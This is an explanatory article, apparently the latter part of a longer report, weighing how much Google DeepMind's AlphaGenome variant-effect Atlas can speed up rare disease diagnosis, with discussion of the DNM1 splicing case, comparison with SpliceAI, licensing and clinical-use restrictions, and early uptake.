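The website, which Google DeepMind says requires "zero coding skills", also makes the predictions available to people who cannot program. A clinical researcher with one puzzling variant can check in a few minutes whether AlphaGenome predicts a splicing change, without asking a computational colleague. Many hospitals have few such colleagues, and cases often have to wait for them.

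The European Bioinformatics Institute plans to add AVI to its Variant Effect Predictor. This could greatly extend the Atlas's reach, because the score would appear beside every variant, even when nobody had considered a non-coding cause. For this to help, laboratories would also have to change their filters. Software like that of the 100,000 Genomes Project, which keeps only variants with a predicted effect on protein, would discard the DNM1 variant before anyone saw its score.

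The Atlas can also suggest a mechanism, which helps researchers choose the right laboratory test first. This can save more time than any improvement in the ranking. In the DNM1 case, the prediction pointed to one splice site beside one exon, so the researchers knew which stretch of DNA to test and what to measure. Without it, a team might have spent weeks measuring the total amount of DNM1 RNA, which could look normal even if the protein was faulty.

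The Atlas can also give researchers hints about how a variant affects gene activity. It catalogues more than 2,500 motifs, short sequences that recur across the genome. Many are places where transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on or off, bind to DNA. If a patient's variant disrupts a motif, researchers can see which protein may no longer bind there and test that directly. Switzerland Omics reports that the Atlas team checked three transcription factors with ChIP-nexus, a method that maps where a protein sits on DNA, and found them at predicted sites.

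Julia Zeitlinger of the Stowers Institute used the motifs to sort transcription factors by what they do in different cells. She told Kahn that mapping thousands of sites "would not have been possible" without the Atlas. This is the most direct statement about speed from anyone who has used the Atlas, but it concerns basic research on gene regulation, and Zeitlinger helped create the resource.

### Why the effect could be small

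Zeitlinger also noted that four decades of experiments have confirmed only a tiny share of the motifs that the model predicts. Laboratories already couldn't test every plausible idea, and the Atlas adds billions more. If testing is the bottleneck, better predictions help only as far as they help researchers choose the right things to test. Žiga Avsec's description of the predictions as "accurate enough to really point us in the right direction" fits this view, since researchers still have to do the follow-up work.

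Large screens ease the bottleneck in some cases. The DNM1 researchers tested 796 variants together, which took far less time per variant than separate experiments would have. But all those variants were in one short stretch of one gene. A patient's candidate variants are usually scattered across many genes, and each may need its own minigene or a different type of test.

Another objection is that researchers could already look up splicing predictions. SpliceAI's developers released precomputed scores for practically every SNV within genes years before the Atlas. Switzerland Omics notes that geneticists also had dbNSFP, a large collection of such scores for protein-altering and splice-related variants. SpliceAI also nearly tied with AlphaGenome in the DNM1 screen, so the Atlas may add little to a careful laboratory's ability in 2020 to find a false splice site near an exon.

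This objection is reasonable for splicing variants but weaker for the rest of the non-coding genome, where older tools were less useful. It also depends on laboratories having used the tools they had. The DNM1 variant remained unexplained even though SpliceAI's scores were freely available to researchers, and if nobody checked them, the problem was habit rather than technology. Showing scores automatically in standard software could change that habit, but scores that people have to remember to look up probably would not, whether they come from SpliceAI or AlphaGenome.

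On balance, the evidence suggests that the Atlas will speed up rare disease research modestly in the near term. It should make reanalysis of stored genomes cheaper and more thorough, especially for splicing, which should lead to some earlier diagnoses. It is unlikely to shorten the typical case by much, because it does little to speed up the slowest steps. That could change if laboratories could test predictions much faster, or if the predictions became reliable enough to need less testing.

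### Who may use the Atlas

The Atlas is free for non-commercial research, but companies need a licence and it is not approved for clinical use. These restrictions affect how much it can speed up rare disease research, because much genetic testing takes place in hospitals and commercial laboratories.

| User | Position |
|---|---|
| Researcher at a university or non-profit institute | Free for non-commercial work |
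| Hospital using the predictions to diagnose a patient | Not validated or approved for this |
| Testing company or drug maker | Needs a commercial licence |
| Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery | Also needs a commercial licence, according to Kahn |

Google DeepMind released the Atlas on 8 September and promised commercial access through Google Cloud "soon". Constantin noted that the company had published no prices. Commercial customers could already use the AlphaGenome model through Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models. A company could pay to run the model on its own variants, but this would not give it access to the predictions stored in the Atlas. By contrast, companies could use AlphaFold's database of protein structures for free.

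Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) predate the Atlas, but they cover the programming interface that now also gives access to it. They bar commercial organisations from using the interface, even for non-commercial work, with an exception for journalism. Researchers may publish their results but may not otherwise share the model's output with a company. A university team that works with a commercial testing laboratory, as many do, would have to be careful about what it passed on.

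The same terms forbid using the output to train models that predict variant effects in a similar way to AlphaGenome. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (December 2025) apply to people who download the model, and permit derived models under certain conditions, including that the derived models remain non-commercial. Researchers who want to combine AlphaGenome's predictions with symptoms in a new program therefore need to check which terms apply to them.

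A laboratory that relies on the predictions for routine work also faces some uncertainty about future access. The terms for the programming interface allow Google to introduce fees with a month's notice, and those for the downloaded model allow it to stop offering access entirely.

The restriction on clinical use is the most important for patients. Both sets of terms forbid using AlphaGenome's output for clinical purposes or relying on it for medical advice. Google DeepMind says in its announcement of the Atlas that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use". According to Kahn, the manuscript describes the Atlas as a research tool that can form only part of the evidence for a diagnosis.

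Researchers can still use the Atlas to find a candidate, as the Broad team did, and then gather evidence that does not depend on the prediction. In the United States, a certified clinical laboratory normally has to confirm a research finding before doctors act on it. The laboratory can use ordinary sequencing to check that the patient has the variant, and classify it using the experiments, the family's DNA and the published cases. This approach is sensible, but it adds a handover between two organisations, and a hospital without a research partner cannot easily use it.

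The planned addition to the Variant Effect Predictor raises a licensing problem, because companies and clinical laboratories use that program as well as academic researchers. In the statement Kahn quotes, Ewan Birney does not explain how the licence would apply to companies and clinical laboratories. Constantin adds that the EU's AI Act treats research and commercial uses differently, with an exemption for research. A commercial diagnostic product built on the Atlas would therefore face legal requirements that an academic project would not.

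### What people have done with it since September

In the three months since its release, the Atlas has been used more widely as a reference than as a proven source of diagnoses. The GeneBe website now shows AVI scores beside those of older programs, so visitors can compare them for a single variant. In October, the developers of the ARGUS system used AVI when analyzing a common variant associated with colorectal cancer. Neither example involves a new rare disease diagnosis.

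No published diagnosis after the DNM1 case appears to credit the Atlas. This is weak evidence that the Atlas doesn't speed up research, because three months is a short time in this field. A team that found a promising variant on the first day could still be waiting for laboratory results, and would then have to write up and publish the case. Clinical laboratories may also use the Atlas for ideas without mentioning it in their reports.

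Outside opinion has remained favourable but cautious. In Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, published on 23 September, Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute in London said the Atlas "looks like a great resource". The article describes him as not involved with the Atlas, although Google DeepMind's announcement thanks a Greg Findlay for technical support and feedback. The article also warns that the predictions are not always accurate.

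Google returned to the subject on 17 November with *How genome mapping can help researchers better understand disease* (Lanquist, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind research scientist explains the potential of AlphaGenome and the Atlas. By then the company had released AlphaGenome 2. If Google DeepMind recalculates the Atlas with the newer model, laboratories will have to repeat their searches. With stored scores, that would take minutes per patient, but specialists would have to review any new candidates from the beginning.
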